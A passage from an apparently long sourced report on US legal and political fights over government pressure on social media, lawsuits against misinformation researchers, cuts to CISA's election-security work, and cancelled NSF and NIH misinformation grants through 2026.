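Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that Hines had standing and that the White House had coerced Facebook. He focused on pressure over COVID rather than on the election agencies. In March 2021 a White House adviser, Andy Slavitt, told Facebook that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it". In May the press secretary called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and added that Biden supported a "robust anti-trust program". In July Biden said that platforms were "killing people". Facebook had reason to worry because it depended on legal protection under Section 230 and needed federal help in a dispute with Europe over data transfers. It asked how to "get back to a good place" with the White House and tightened its rules within weeks.

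Some of Alito's strongest evidence concerned posts suggesting that the coronavirus had leaked from a laboratory. In February 2021, Facebook began removing such posts instead of demoting them, and one of its executives later explained that the company was "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". Barrett wrote that Facebook had announced stricter COVID rules early that month, before White House officials began communicating with it, but neither justice reconciled the two accounts.

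Alito also argued that the majority had demanded too much proof of causation. In a 2019 case about the census, the Court let states challenge a citizenship question because it would predictably discourage some households from responding, without requiring the states to identify those households. Barrett replied that the evidence in the census case clearly showed the question's effect, while Facebook had restricted Hines before the White House got involved.

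Her answer leaves a practical problem, because users can see that a post has disappeared but not who wrote to the platform about it. In this case, the officials' emails came out only through a congressional subpoena and discovery, the process in which each side must give evidence to the other. Sperry (2024) concluded in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that "challenging backdoor censorship just got a lot harder".

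Plaintiffs can still sometimes establish standing. In *Dressen v. Flaherty*, another suit over COVID posts, a judge dismissed the case for the time being but found that the plaintiffs had standing to sue two White House officials, because platforms had removed the plaintiffs' posts at about the time the officials were pressing for removals. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*, thought the judge was confusing correlation with causation.

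### The 2026 settlement

Back in Louisiana, Doughty let the plaintiffs look for more evidence of standing. Then Trump returned to office, and his January 2025 executive order adopted their view of what had happened. Two of the doctors suing the government took jobs in it and withdrew from the case. Jay Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health, and Kulldorff took a post in the health department. On March 23, 2026, the remaining parties signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Doughty approved it, according to Particle's news summary *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*.

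The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana forbids three agencies, for ten years, to threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The agencies also may not direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions. These limits protect only posts by Hines, Hoft, Aaron Kheriaty (the third doctor), and the two states' agencies and officials acting in their official roles. The agencies may still give platforms information to use as the platforms wish, and they may call a post wrong if they attach no threat. After a violation, an agency has at least 15 business days to fix the problem. If it fails to, the court can order it to retract the offending statement and declare that statement void, but cannot fine it.

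| Officials | Fifth Circuit's view in 2023 | Covered by the 2026 decree? |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Probably coerced and significantly encouraged | No |
| Surgeon General's Office | Same, acting with the White House | Yes |
| FBI | Probably coerced and significantly encouraged | No |
| CDC | Significantly encouraged only | Yes |
| CISA | Significantly encouraged only | Yes |

The decree therefore leaves out the White House, whose messages were the core of Alito's case. It also settles no facts, because the two sides agreed that it was not an admission about any claim. By then, neither had much reason to defend the Biden administration's conduct. Yet Eric Schmitt, who had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general and was now a senator, announced in the subtitle of *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt,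 2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. The decree's introduction does quote Trump's order to that effect, but the order expresses the president's opinion rather than a court's finding.

The parties also agreed that speech doesn't lose its constitutional protection when officials or academics label it "misinformation". That was already the law, and the agreement doesn't stop scholars from using the word.

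### Why both sides cite Murthy

Each side can quote *Murthy* in its favor. The day after the decision, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory* (2024) presented it as a blow against conspiracy theories. Welcoming the decree two years later, the Louisiana Attorney General acknowledged the ruling on standing but quoted Alito's judgement that the officials' conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional".

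Barrett's opinion weakens the broadest version of the censorship theory, in which platforms simply carried out federal orders. She found repeated examples of companies refusing requests or acting before anyone asked. But she accepted that officials had influenced some decisions. The ruling that these plaintiffs could not sue does not clear the officials. Alito's dissent has no legal force, however strong its evidence about the White House may be.

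### The suit against the researchers

America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed *Hines v. Stamos* on May 2, 2023, on behalf of Hines and Hoft. The defendants included Stanford, Stamos, DiResta, Starbird, Graphika, the Atlantic Council's lab and the Aspen Institute. The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had conspired with the government, and sought damages for a class of "millions".

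In December 2024 Doughty refused to dismiss the suit and allowed discovery on whether the defendants had enough connection with Louisiana for his court to hear the case. America First Legal predicted in *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory* that the evidence would show "active steps to censor citizens in Louisiana and others around the country".

Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026, for lack of standing and jurisdiction. DiResta (2026), a defendant, wrote an angry account of the case in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, but she quoted the ruling on the main points. Hines's material appeared in a single ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope, and no document showed anyone reporting one of her posts to a platform. Gateway Pundit appeared in 19 tickets, and analysts sent some of these to platforms. The companies sometimes declined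 to act, and in one case Facebook had labeled the post hours before the report arrived.

Only Hines appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against her on November 24, 2026, in an opinion that DiResta (2026) also quoted at length in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*. Her argument relied on timing. In September 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 pages and posts, including one of hers, and Facebook acted against her page within a day. The judges found no communication about her between the partnership and Facebook, and Facebook had never removed the post.

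Hines can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Fifth Circuit's opinion sets no precedent. It also rests on standing, so it does not settle when a university working with officials might become the government's agent. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* therefore went too far in claiming that academic researchers cannot violate anyone's First Amendment rights, although Hines had no evidence that the researchers in this case had done anything to her.

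### Costs without a finding

Defendants start paying for lawyers long before a court examines the evidence, and in American courts each side usually pays its own legal fees. *Hines v. Stamos* took three and a half years and, by DiResta's account, limited what she could say in public. In his 2023 opinion against the government, Doughty had four times attributed to her a remark about getting around First Amendment questions. She says that she never made the remark and that she did not feel free to correct a judge who was also hearing the case against her.

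DiResta blames the loss of her job on the combination of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure, and nobody can tell how much the suit alone contributed. Outsiders also cannot confirm her view that the plaintiffs' lawyers cared more about burdening the researchers than about winning, but the burden did not depend on the lawyers' motives. When America First Legal celebrated the order for discovery in 2024, it noted that the Observatory had shut down and that the partnership had not operated in that year's election. No court had found by then, or has found since, that the researchers censored anyone.

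The outcomes of the two cases look odd side by side. The *Missouri* plaintiffs lost at the Supreme Court, but their consent decree lets them ask the government to pay their lawyers, and the government promised not to dispute that they had prevailed. The researchers won in both courts that ruled on the suit against them, but DiResta expects America First Legal to "walk away with no consequences".

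## Election security after 2020

CISA, one of the agencies that Missouri and Louisiana sued, also helped election offices protect their computers. That help once had supporters in both parties, and Trump's appointees built it up. After he lost the 2020 election, Trump turned against the agency, and in his second term his administration fired or reassigned all of its election specialists. States went into the November 2026 midterms with much less federal help than they had in 2024.

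### How states came to trust CISA

State officials did not want federal help at first. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the Department of Homeland Security declared election systems "critical infrastructure", a category that also includes dams and power plants. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states, feared a federal takeover and passed a bipartisan resolution asking the new administration to undo the decision. The decision stood, and Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026) describes how the states changed their minds.

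CISA began work in 2018. Its first director, Chris Krebs, told states that its help was voluntary and that they remained in control. When election offices asked, CISA scanned their systems for weak points, practiced responding to attacks with their staff, and checked the physical security of their buildings. It also arranged for companies such as Microsoft and Facebook to tell election officials what they knew about foreign interference. Matt Crane, then a county clerk in Colorado, had worried that CISA would go too far. He credited Krebs and a colleague, Matt Masterson, with "drawing clear lines in the sand", and later worked for the agency as a contractor.

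By late 2018 all 50 states had joined the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a network through which election offices warn one another about threats. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security ran it with federal money. If hackers tried to guess passwords in one county, other counties could hear about it and check their own systems. In 2020 officials also reported false posts through the center, so one organization handled both computer attacks and rumors.

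### Rumor Control and the dismissal of Krebs

In 2020, CISA also set up a web page called Rumor Control to rebut false claims about the vote. Unlike flagging, this involved the agency publishing its own statements. But many of the false claims came from the president, who had appointed CISA's director, and from his supporters, so the agency was contradicting him.

Later that November, CISA, state officials and election technology companies wrote in a joint public statement that "the November 3rd election was the most secure in American history." The statement is still on the website of NASS, the secretaries of state's association. Trump fired CISA's director, Chris Krebs, within days of its release. Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* reproduces the posts announcing the dismissal, in which Trump claimed that "glitches" in voting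 machines had changed votes from Trump to Biden.

The statement was bolder than it needed to be. Nobody can rank every American election by security, and the signatories added that officials were still "reviewing and double checking" the results. The signatories also included representatives of three companies that make voting equipment, who had an obvious interest in the election being judged secure. A statement that officials had found no sign of tampering would have been easier to defend, though Krebs would probably still have lost his job.

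Later evidence supported CISA. Trump's main example was Antrim County, Michigan, which he called "absolute proof" of a stolen election. Early results there had credited some Republican votes to Democrats. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, Attorney General William Barr called in specialists from CISA and the FBI in mid-December and asked if someone could have hacked the election. They explained that a clerk had made a mistake when updating the ballot designs on the machines. Barr passed this explanation on to Trump and then offered his resignation. A hand count of the county's paper ballots soon confirmed there had been no fraud.

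### When real flaws become proof of fraud

Computer scientists who study voting machines had warned for years that the machines had security flaws. After the 2020 election, people who believed it had been stolen cited those flaws as proof. *After Trump tweets Defcon hacking video, voting security experts call BS* (Goodin, 2020) reports that Trump claimed Dominion voting machines had deleted 2.7 million of his votes, and that he shared a video of voting equipment at Defcon, a hacking conference. The hacking in such demonstrations is real, but it is not evidence of what happened in November.

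On November 16, 2020, Tony Adams, Andrew Appel, Arlene Ash and 56 other specialists responded to claims of computer fraud in an open letter, *Scientists say no credible evidence of computer fraud in the 2020 election*. They stood by their warnings and agreed with the National Academies that no realistic method can fully secure voting computers against attack. But they wrote that "we have never claimed that technical vulnerabilities have actually been exploited" to change the outcome of an American election. They also said the fraud claims they knew of were either unsupported or made no technical sense.

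A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, and demonstrating one is not evidence that an attack happened. A researcher can demonstrate a vulnerability with a single machine, plenty of time and unsupervised access. To change the result in a state, an attacker would also have to reach enough machines, get past seals and other safeguards, and avoid detection by election staff and intelligence agencies. Where voters mark paper ballots, the false totals would have to survive any hand count. Evidence of an actual attack might be altered software on a machine that counted votes, or a mismatch between the paper ballots and the reported totals.

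The specialists were careful to write only that nobody had produced credible evidence of an altered outcome, which is a weaker claim than saying that no attack took place. They also urged every state to adopt risk-limiting audits, in which officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand and keep counting until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. Such an audit can settle a dispute without requiring anyone to trust the machines or the experts.

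*Experts Claiming ‘No Evidence’ Of 2020 Fraud Sounded The Alarm* (2020), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, compared the letter with one from 2017 in which experts had asked Congress and the states to fix weaknesses in the voting system. It said the experts "now say there were no election problems". That was wrong, since the signatories had repeated in 2020 that the weaknesses were serious. But readers who had heard for years that the machines were unsafe could easily think the experts had changed their minds. Researchers who want money to fix a flaw have reason to stress how dangerous it is, and few people remember the qualifications.

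The same confusion later appeared in government documents. In April 2025 Trump accused Krebs of "categorically dismissing" serious vulnerabilities in voting machines, as if these were evidence against the 2020 result. At about that time, political appointees at Homeland Security asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it, according to Raw Story's *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026). Testing voting machines is ordinary security work. Academics do it too, but they normally publish their methods so that others can check the results. A secret test could have found a real flaw without showing whether the 2020 count was wrong.

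### What the administration cut

The cuts began within weeks of Trump's return to office. Michigan Public's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump* (2025) reported on the first cuts. The Federalist's *Trump’s Next Target In Dismantling The Censorship Complex Is CISA* (2025) welcomed the end of the Global Engagement Center, which the magazine accused of censoring it.

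| When | Part of the government | What the administration did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | CISA | Put disinformation staff and 10 regional election advisers on leave | Michigan Public |
| From February 2025 | CISA | Froze other election work, then fired or transferred all of the three dozen or so election specialists | ProPublica |
| Early 2025 | FBI | Disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force | ProPublica |
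| Early 2025 | EI-ISAC and a sister network for state and local governments | Halted about $10 million a year in funding for the two | Votebeat |
| April 2025 | State Department | Announced that it had eliminated the Global Engagement Center | The Federalist |
| August 2025 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Dismantled the Foreign Malign Influence Center | ProPublica |

The administration also disbanded the National Security Council group that coordinated federal work on elections. CISA as a whole lost about 1,000 employees (Associated Press, *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go*, Fortune, 2026), or about a third of its workforce (Landers, *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*, PBS, 2026). Most of those who left cannot have been election specialists, since the agency had only about three dozen.

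In a separate memorandum of April 9, 2025, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump called Krebs "a significant bad-faith actor" and accused him of using CISA to suppress conservative views. He ordered agencies to revoke any security clearance Krebs held and to suspend those of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. He also told the Attorney General and the Homeland Security Secretary to review Krebs's conduct in office and all of CISA's activities over the previous six years for compliance with Trump's January order on censorship.

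Krebs left SentinelOne a week later to fight the investigation, according to Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025). Mediaite's *DOJ’s Shocking Investigation Into Chris Krebs For Stating Trump Lost 2020 Election* reported that officials confirmed in May that the investigation was under way. No charges against him have become public since then.

On October 23, 2026, the authorities arrested two former FBI officials who had overseen the Foreign Influence Task Force, according to Law360's *Feds Say Ex-FBI Brass Lies To Congress About Hunter Biden*. Prosecutors accuse them of lying about their part in investigating the origins of Hunter Biden's laptop before the 2020 election, according to KSL's *2 ex-FBI officials charged with lying about involvement in investigation*. No court has yet tested the charges.

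### The reasons officials gave

A CISA spokesman told Votebeat that the agency had "refocused on its core mission" and would no longer do the work it had done under Biden, which he said had included "electioneering and censorship". Homeland Security gave ProPublica a similar explanation and also complained about the agency's "ballooning budget". The intelligence director's office called its own center redundant and said other staff had taken over the work. Former officials, including one who had worked at the center, told ProPublica that the work had largely stopped.

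Those reasons fit some of the cuts better than others. An administration that regards contact with platforms as censorship has an obvious reason to end it, and it can reasonably ask whether a security agency should publish rebuttals of political claims. But the regional advisers helped local offices with security, and EI-ISAC sent out warnings about hackers. Officials said CISA wanted to spend the money for the two networks on "mission critical areas", but CISA's mission was to protect critical infrastructure, which still included election systems.

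The Krebs memorandum suggests another motive. In it, Trump accused Krebs of censorship, but also of having "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". The second accusation is about Krebs's factual conclusion, which the Antrim hand count and the failure of Trump's lawsuits supported. David Becker, a former Justice Department lawyer who runs a nonpartisan election group, told Votebeat (2025) that Trump's demand for a review illustrated how weak the allegations about 2020 were.

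### How states filled the gap

The 2024 presidential election shows what security support the states later lost. On Election Day, the Center for Internet Security ran an online situation room around the clock for about 1,300 participants. They sent in roughly 50 reports, more than half of them about people probing systems or trying to guess passwords, according to the center's *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* (2024). CISA ran its own war room, as it had in every federal election since 2018, and updated reporters every few hours. The Spokesman-Review reported at least 227 bomb threats during the election. CISA used its war room to gather intelligence on such threats and send it to election offices across the country.

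CISA did not open its situation room for the November 2025 elections. *Election security cutbacks force local officials to go it alone* (Axios, 2025) quotes Brianna Lennon, a county clerk in Missouri, who said it was "kind of heartbreaking" to watch a decade of partnerships fall apart. EI-ISAC survived by charging for membership. Its chair, the Florida election supervisor Paul Lux, planned to run a situation room with private companies during the 2026 primaries and have it ready for November. He also hoped to include small offices that could not afford the fee.

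States replaced the other services as best they could. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system and report how they did it. Pennsylvania stretched its budget to pay outside firms and nonprofits, and California's election offices turned to state agencies. Georgia was better prepared, because its emergency management agency already did much of the scanning. Universities could offer less help with rumors than in 2020, because Stanford had stopped its live election monitoring.

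Iranian hackers defaced Arizona's online portal for candidates in 2025. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes's office then began helping counties directly and trading information with other states. In *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026), Fontes called the result a "loose and often informal network" that was far weaker than a committed federal agency would be.

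Election security work had lost trust as well as funding. Three election technology companies told Votebeat that they had begun withholding sensitive information from CISA, and some companies feared that officials might expose or misuse information about weaknesses in their products. Homeland Security had appointed Heather Honey to a new elections post, although she had spread a false claim that Pennsylvania counted more ballots than it had voters in 2020. In July 2026 the Justice Department warned all 50 states that it would prosecute officials who knowingly kept noncitizens on the voter rolls. Several secretaries of state told Johnson that the federal government was now the greatest threat to their elections.

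Most of the secretaries quoted in these reports are Democrats, who have their own reasons to criticize Trump. But Gabriel Sterling, a Georgia Republican who had long been skeptical of how CISA disclosed vulnerabilities, also thought the agency had worked better under Krebs. "Now, I have no idea what the goal is," he told Votebeat.

KQ2 reported that CISA still provided some services to election offices, and in August 2026 the agency held a security call with state officials. On September 24, 40 days before the vote, it published a 13-page plan that Homeland Security had promised for mid-August. Nevada's Democratic secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, summed up the plan for the Associated Press as "yeah, nice effort". *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Arizona still intended to accept federal help on Election Day, but that officials warned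 that smaller jurisdictions had fewer resources.

### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Just before the 2026 midterms, election security experts told CNN that federal channels for warning states about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. CNN also reported that American intelligence was still tracking influence efforts by Russia, China and Iran (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). The New York Times wrote that CISA would be "largely absent" on Election Day (quoted in Political Wire, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

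The disruption that many experts had feared on Election Day had mostly not appeared by that night, according to *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026). A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one polling place in Ohio. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. One state election office recorded failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its page for finding ballot drop boxes. Analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9:30 that evening, according to *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

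The quiet election day counts against the most alarming forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm. Fewer people watching for foreign operations will report fewer of them, and some operations come to light only months later. States were also still benefiting from years of federal training. Ryan Macias, a security expert who has worked for CISA, expected many offices to keep the basic habits they had learned. Those habits may fade as staff leave and systems change. For now, the clearest effects are higher costs for states, uneven protection for small offices, and less sharing of information about weaknesses.

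### Did correcting rumors endanger the technical work?

CISA might have kept more Republican support if it had left rumors alone. Route Fifty's *Trump’s cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025) noted that many Republicans came to regard the agency's reports to social media companies as censorship. Its contacts with the Election Integrity Partnership added to their suspicion. Administration spokesmen cited this work when the agency was cut, but the cuts also hurt its scans and security advice. If another body had handled the reports to platforms, officials would have had a harder time citing "censorship" to explain why counties could no longer get penetration tests.

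But only technical staff can answer rumors about voting machines. When Barr asked if someone had hacked the vote in Antrim County, CISA's specialists had to examine what the machines had done, and their answer contradicted the president. An agency that secures voting machines has to tell the public whether they counted correctly, even if it stops forwarding posts to Facebook. Trump fired Krebs over that kind of answer. As late as November 2026, Trump's latest nominee to lead CISA would not tell senators who had won the popular vote in 2020, according to Scripps News' *Trump nominee to lead election security agency* (2026).

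The example of the Election Assistance Commission also suggests that a narrower mission would have given only limited protection. This small federal agency oversees testing and standards for voting machines, and the law requires its membership to be bipartisan. In January 2026 Lux suggested that such a body might have more success than CISA in working with election offices. In July the White House fired its two Democratic commissioners, and a Republican commissioner reportedly resigned. The firings may have happened more because Trump wanted to control federal agencies than because of anything the commission had done, but its technical role and bipartisan design did not prevent them.

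## Cuts to government and foundation funding

The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for much of the university research on misinformation. In April 2025, NSF announced that it would stop funding work meant to combat misinformation, and it ended dozens of grants partway through. Health officials had begun to avoid the subject two years earlier, under President Biden.

### How a grant starts and how it can end

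A university applies for an NSF grant on behalf of one of its researchers. Outside experts usually review the proposal for intellectual merit (what it could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (how it could benefit the country), two criteria set by law. An NSF program officer then recommends whether to fund it. Bainbridge (2025), in *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, describes a faster route for urgent studies, in which a program officer can recommend up to $200,000 without outside review. Larger grants often last five years, and NSF may release the money a year at a time. If the agency cancels a grant in its second year, the university loses whatever it has not yet spent, including money it had planned to use to pay students and staff.

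An agency can end a grant early if the recipient breaks its terms or agrees to stop. Government-wide rules also let it do so when an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, in *State of New Jersey v. United States Office of Management and Budget* (2026), traced this clause to August 2020, during Trump's first term. The Biden administration kept it with small changes in 2024. The later lawsuits depended partly on whether "priorities" means the ones an agency had when it made the award or any that new leaders adopt later.

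### What NSF cancelled

On April 18, 2025, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, announced that the agency would not support research aimed at combating misinformation if the research could be used "to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) tied the policy to Trump's January order on censorship. The same announcement restricted grants on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which accounted for far more of the cancellations.

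Universities received form letters and could not appeal. NSF said there was nothing to dispute because it was not accusing anyone of misconduct or of breaking the terms of a grant. It also returned new proposals that did not fit its priorities, in some cases after outside experts had reviewed them.

Published totals of terminated National Science Foundation (NSF) awards vary because they cover different dates and count different things. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office whose staff had arrived at NSF that week, announced its own figure on X (*National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, The New York Times, 2025). The American Institute of Physics used a list from NSF's staff union that counted a joint project once for each university involved.

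| What the figure covers | Grants cancelled | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE's announcement, which called them all DEI grants | 402 | $233 million in "savings" | The New York Times |
| A spreadsheet from the first days | About 430 | $328 million | Nextgov/FCW |
| The union's list for April 18 to 25 | More than 1,000 | Not given | AIP |
| NSF's own list, May 23 | 1,752 | Not given | Bainbridge |
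| Grants with "misinformation" or "disinformation" in the abstract | 68 | Not given | Bainbridge |

Misinformation grants were therefore about 4 percent of the cancellations on NSF's list, but the agency had cancelled more than a third of its active grants on the subject, and possibly far more. Bainbridge's search found 314 grants, old and new, whose abstracts contained one of the two words. NSF had cancelled 68 of them, and most of the other 246 were already finished.

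The count of 68 grants is a rough measure. Some mentioned misinformation only in passing, and NSF did not give a reason for ending each one. It may have ended some because they involved DEI, or because of where the researchers worked. Nearly 200 of the grants cancelled by late May belonged to Harvard, which had lost its awards as a group, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). There is also no official figure for the value of the misinformation grants. If they were as large on average as those in Nextgov/FCW's spreadsheet, they were worth about $52 million when NSF awarded them, and the researchers had already spent part of that.

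Cancellations continued after 2025. In June 2026, Scott's *NSF grant data update* (2026) for Grant Witness, an independent website that tracks cancelled grants, reported a new round. It put the unspent value of all NSF grants then cancelled, on every subject, at $762 million.

### Health research retreated earlier

In September 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office, the *Washington Post* reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had frozen a $150 million program on communicating medical information, citing legal and regulatory threats. Researchers were facing subpoenas and lawsuits at the time, and Doughty had just ordered several health officials to stop pressing platforms about posts.

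Wen-Ying Sylvia Chou oversaw hundreds of projects on social media and digital health at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, and resigned in January 2026. In *The Future of Online Misinformation Research*, Chou (2026) recalls that leaders cancelled communication research in 2023 because they feared people would call it controversial. They thought it best to stop the work or, "at a minimum, call it something else". As far as her account shows, nobody had ordered them to do so.

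In 2025 NIH began ending active grants. The first one Chou lost had "misinformation" in its title and funded a test of a way to make people less vulnerable to falsehoods. She doesn't say how many more she lost.

### Should taxpayers pay for this research?

The administration argues that public money should not support work that others can use to restrict lawful speech. NSF, in terms close to those of Trump's order, objected to research that could be used against speech "in a manner that advances a preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate". No scholar has a right to a grant, and NSF has always set its priorities within policies made by Congress and the president. On this view, scholars remain free to study misinformation with other funding.

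Some of the projects NSF funded gave critics reason for concern. In a February 2024 report, the House Judiciary Committee accused the agency of paying for tools to censor speech on a large scale. One of its examples was WiseDex, a University of Michigan project to help platforms match posts with claims already judged false. In its pitch to companies, the team offered to relieve them of a responsibility it called "censorship". NSF also gave the Stanford and Washington researchers a grant less than a year after their partnership had reported election posts to platforms. Chou, who had managed NIH grants, now calls for research that exposes major spreaders of misinformation and describes continuing the work as "an act of necessary defiance". Republicans who already suspected that the people awarding grants had taken a side would find support for that in her article.

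Researchers reply that most grants paid for studies of what people read and believe, and that none of these studies involved removing posts. Bainbridge's examples of completed projects support them. Robert Garrett of Ohio State University received $536,771 for surveys and experiments on political falsehoods. In one experiment, he and a graduate student tested whether correcting a false claim worked better as people read it or a few minutes later. Immediate corrections worked slightly better overall, but only because of people already inclined to reject the claim. People who wanted to believe it trusted the source of the correction less. A platform could use this result to design warning labels, and a critic could cite it as evidence that such labels do little for the people who most need persuading.

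Bainbridge also lists 15 grants from the start of the pandemic, only one of which is titled as an effort to counter misinformation. Most of the others concerned how people communicated about the virus and its risks, or how information about it spread.

The two sides are partly talking about different grants. NSF could have stopped funding tools that sort users' posts and kept funding surveys and experiments. Its wording seemed to allow this, since it ruled out only research "with the goal of combating" misinformation. But the phrase "could be used" is very broad, because almost any finding about persuasion could help someone who wants to restrict speech. NSF also cancelled grants that had little to do with content moderation. Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for teaching the public about AI.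 Of her three NSF grants, it was the one she had thought "totally safe". She received no explanation and guessed that the reason was the word "misinformation" in the abstract. NSF denied that researchers had to avoid a list of words.

### What the courts restored

Researchers won the first court rulings. In June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts called NIH's cancellation of hundreds of grants "void and illegal" and ordered the agency to restore some of them (Waldman 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). A week later, a judge in California ordered three agencies to restore grants they had taken from University of California researchers. By the end of June, NSF had reinstated 114 awards.

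The Supreme Court then made such cases harder to win. In August 2025 it held in the NIH case that a researcher who sues to make an agency resume paying a cancelled grant is in effect trying to enforce a contract. Ordinary federal judges probably cannot decide those claims, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims, where suits for money against the government are heard.

In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals applied that ruling to the University of California grants in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). Researchers who complained only that they had received a form letter with no explanation lost their protection. Those whose grants the agencies had cancelled under Trump's DEI orders kept it, because the agencies had probably cancelled the grants for the views they seemed to express, which the First Amendment forbids.

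The Supreme Court refused on November 16, 2026 to hear the government's appeal (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026). Roughly a billion dollars in grants was at stake (LAist, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies*, 2026). The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's order in place but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it. The order is also temporary. In July, the researchers asked the trial judge for a final ruling (Chambers, *UC researcher plaintiffs file for class certification and summary judgment*).

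Misinformation researchers gained little from this victory. The suit challenged eight executive orders, but Trump's order on censorship was not among them. A scholar whose misinformation grant had no link to DEI and was ended by form letter therefore belongs to the group that lost in court. That scholar could still argue that NSF was punishing a viewpoint when it objected to research that advances a "preferred narrative". The government would probably answer that it had stopped funding a subject rather than an opinion, which it has far more freedom to do. The Ninth Circuit did not need to settle that question.

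In another case, the Massachusetts court ruled in July 2026 for 20 states, three governors and the District of Columbia on the meaning of the "agency priorities" clause. According to the Maryland Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Brown Wins Ruling Protecting Billions in Critical Federal Funding* (2026), agencies may not cancel the states' existing grants solely because their priorities have changed since the award. The case did not cover grants that agencies had already cancelled. Washington, whose state university runs the largest surviving center from the 2020 partnership, did not join the suit.

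The administration is also trying to change the clause. On May 29, 2026, the White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments proposed new grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* reports that the rules would let an agency end an award that did not serve its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". If the rules take effect, a university could count on a five-year grant only for as long as the current leadership approved of it.

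Congress has blocked the change until December 11, 2026 through a temporary spending law. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Those votes were mainly about keeping the government open, but many Republicans were evidently willing to accept a limit on the president's control of grants. As of mid-November, Congress still had to decide whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026).

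### What foundations did

Private foundations can drop a subject without giving a reason, and scholars can't sue them for it. Foundations' tax filings list the grants they made but not the ones they did not renew. The evidence that foundations have cut funding therefore comes mostly from individual cases, such as the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose founding grants ran out.

Some money went to related subjects. Craig Newmark, whose foundation had been one of the Observatory's two main donors, pledged $100 million to American cybersecurity in September 2024. He was already interested in cybersecurity, so the gift doesn't show that he was abandoning misinformation research. Funders have also left for reasons unrelated to party politics. In 2019 a group of foundations including Hewlett, Knight and the Charles Koch Foundation threatened to stop supporting research on Facebook because the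 company had not delivered data it had promised.

Jackson found that universities had become reluctant to ask for funding, so even willing donors could not always find recipients. The foundations' legal fund eased one of the universities' worries, but it used money that could have paid for research.

The National Academies found that new misinformation grants peaked in 2021, which was also before the Twitter Files and the congressional subpoenas. Some decline was likely once emergency money for COVID research ran out, and no count of grants can show how much of the decline came from that rather than from donors' fear of controversy.

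### Did scholars say less?

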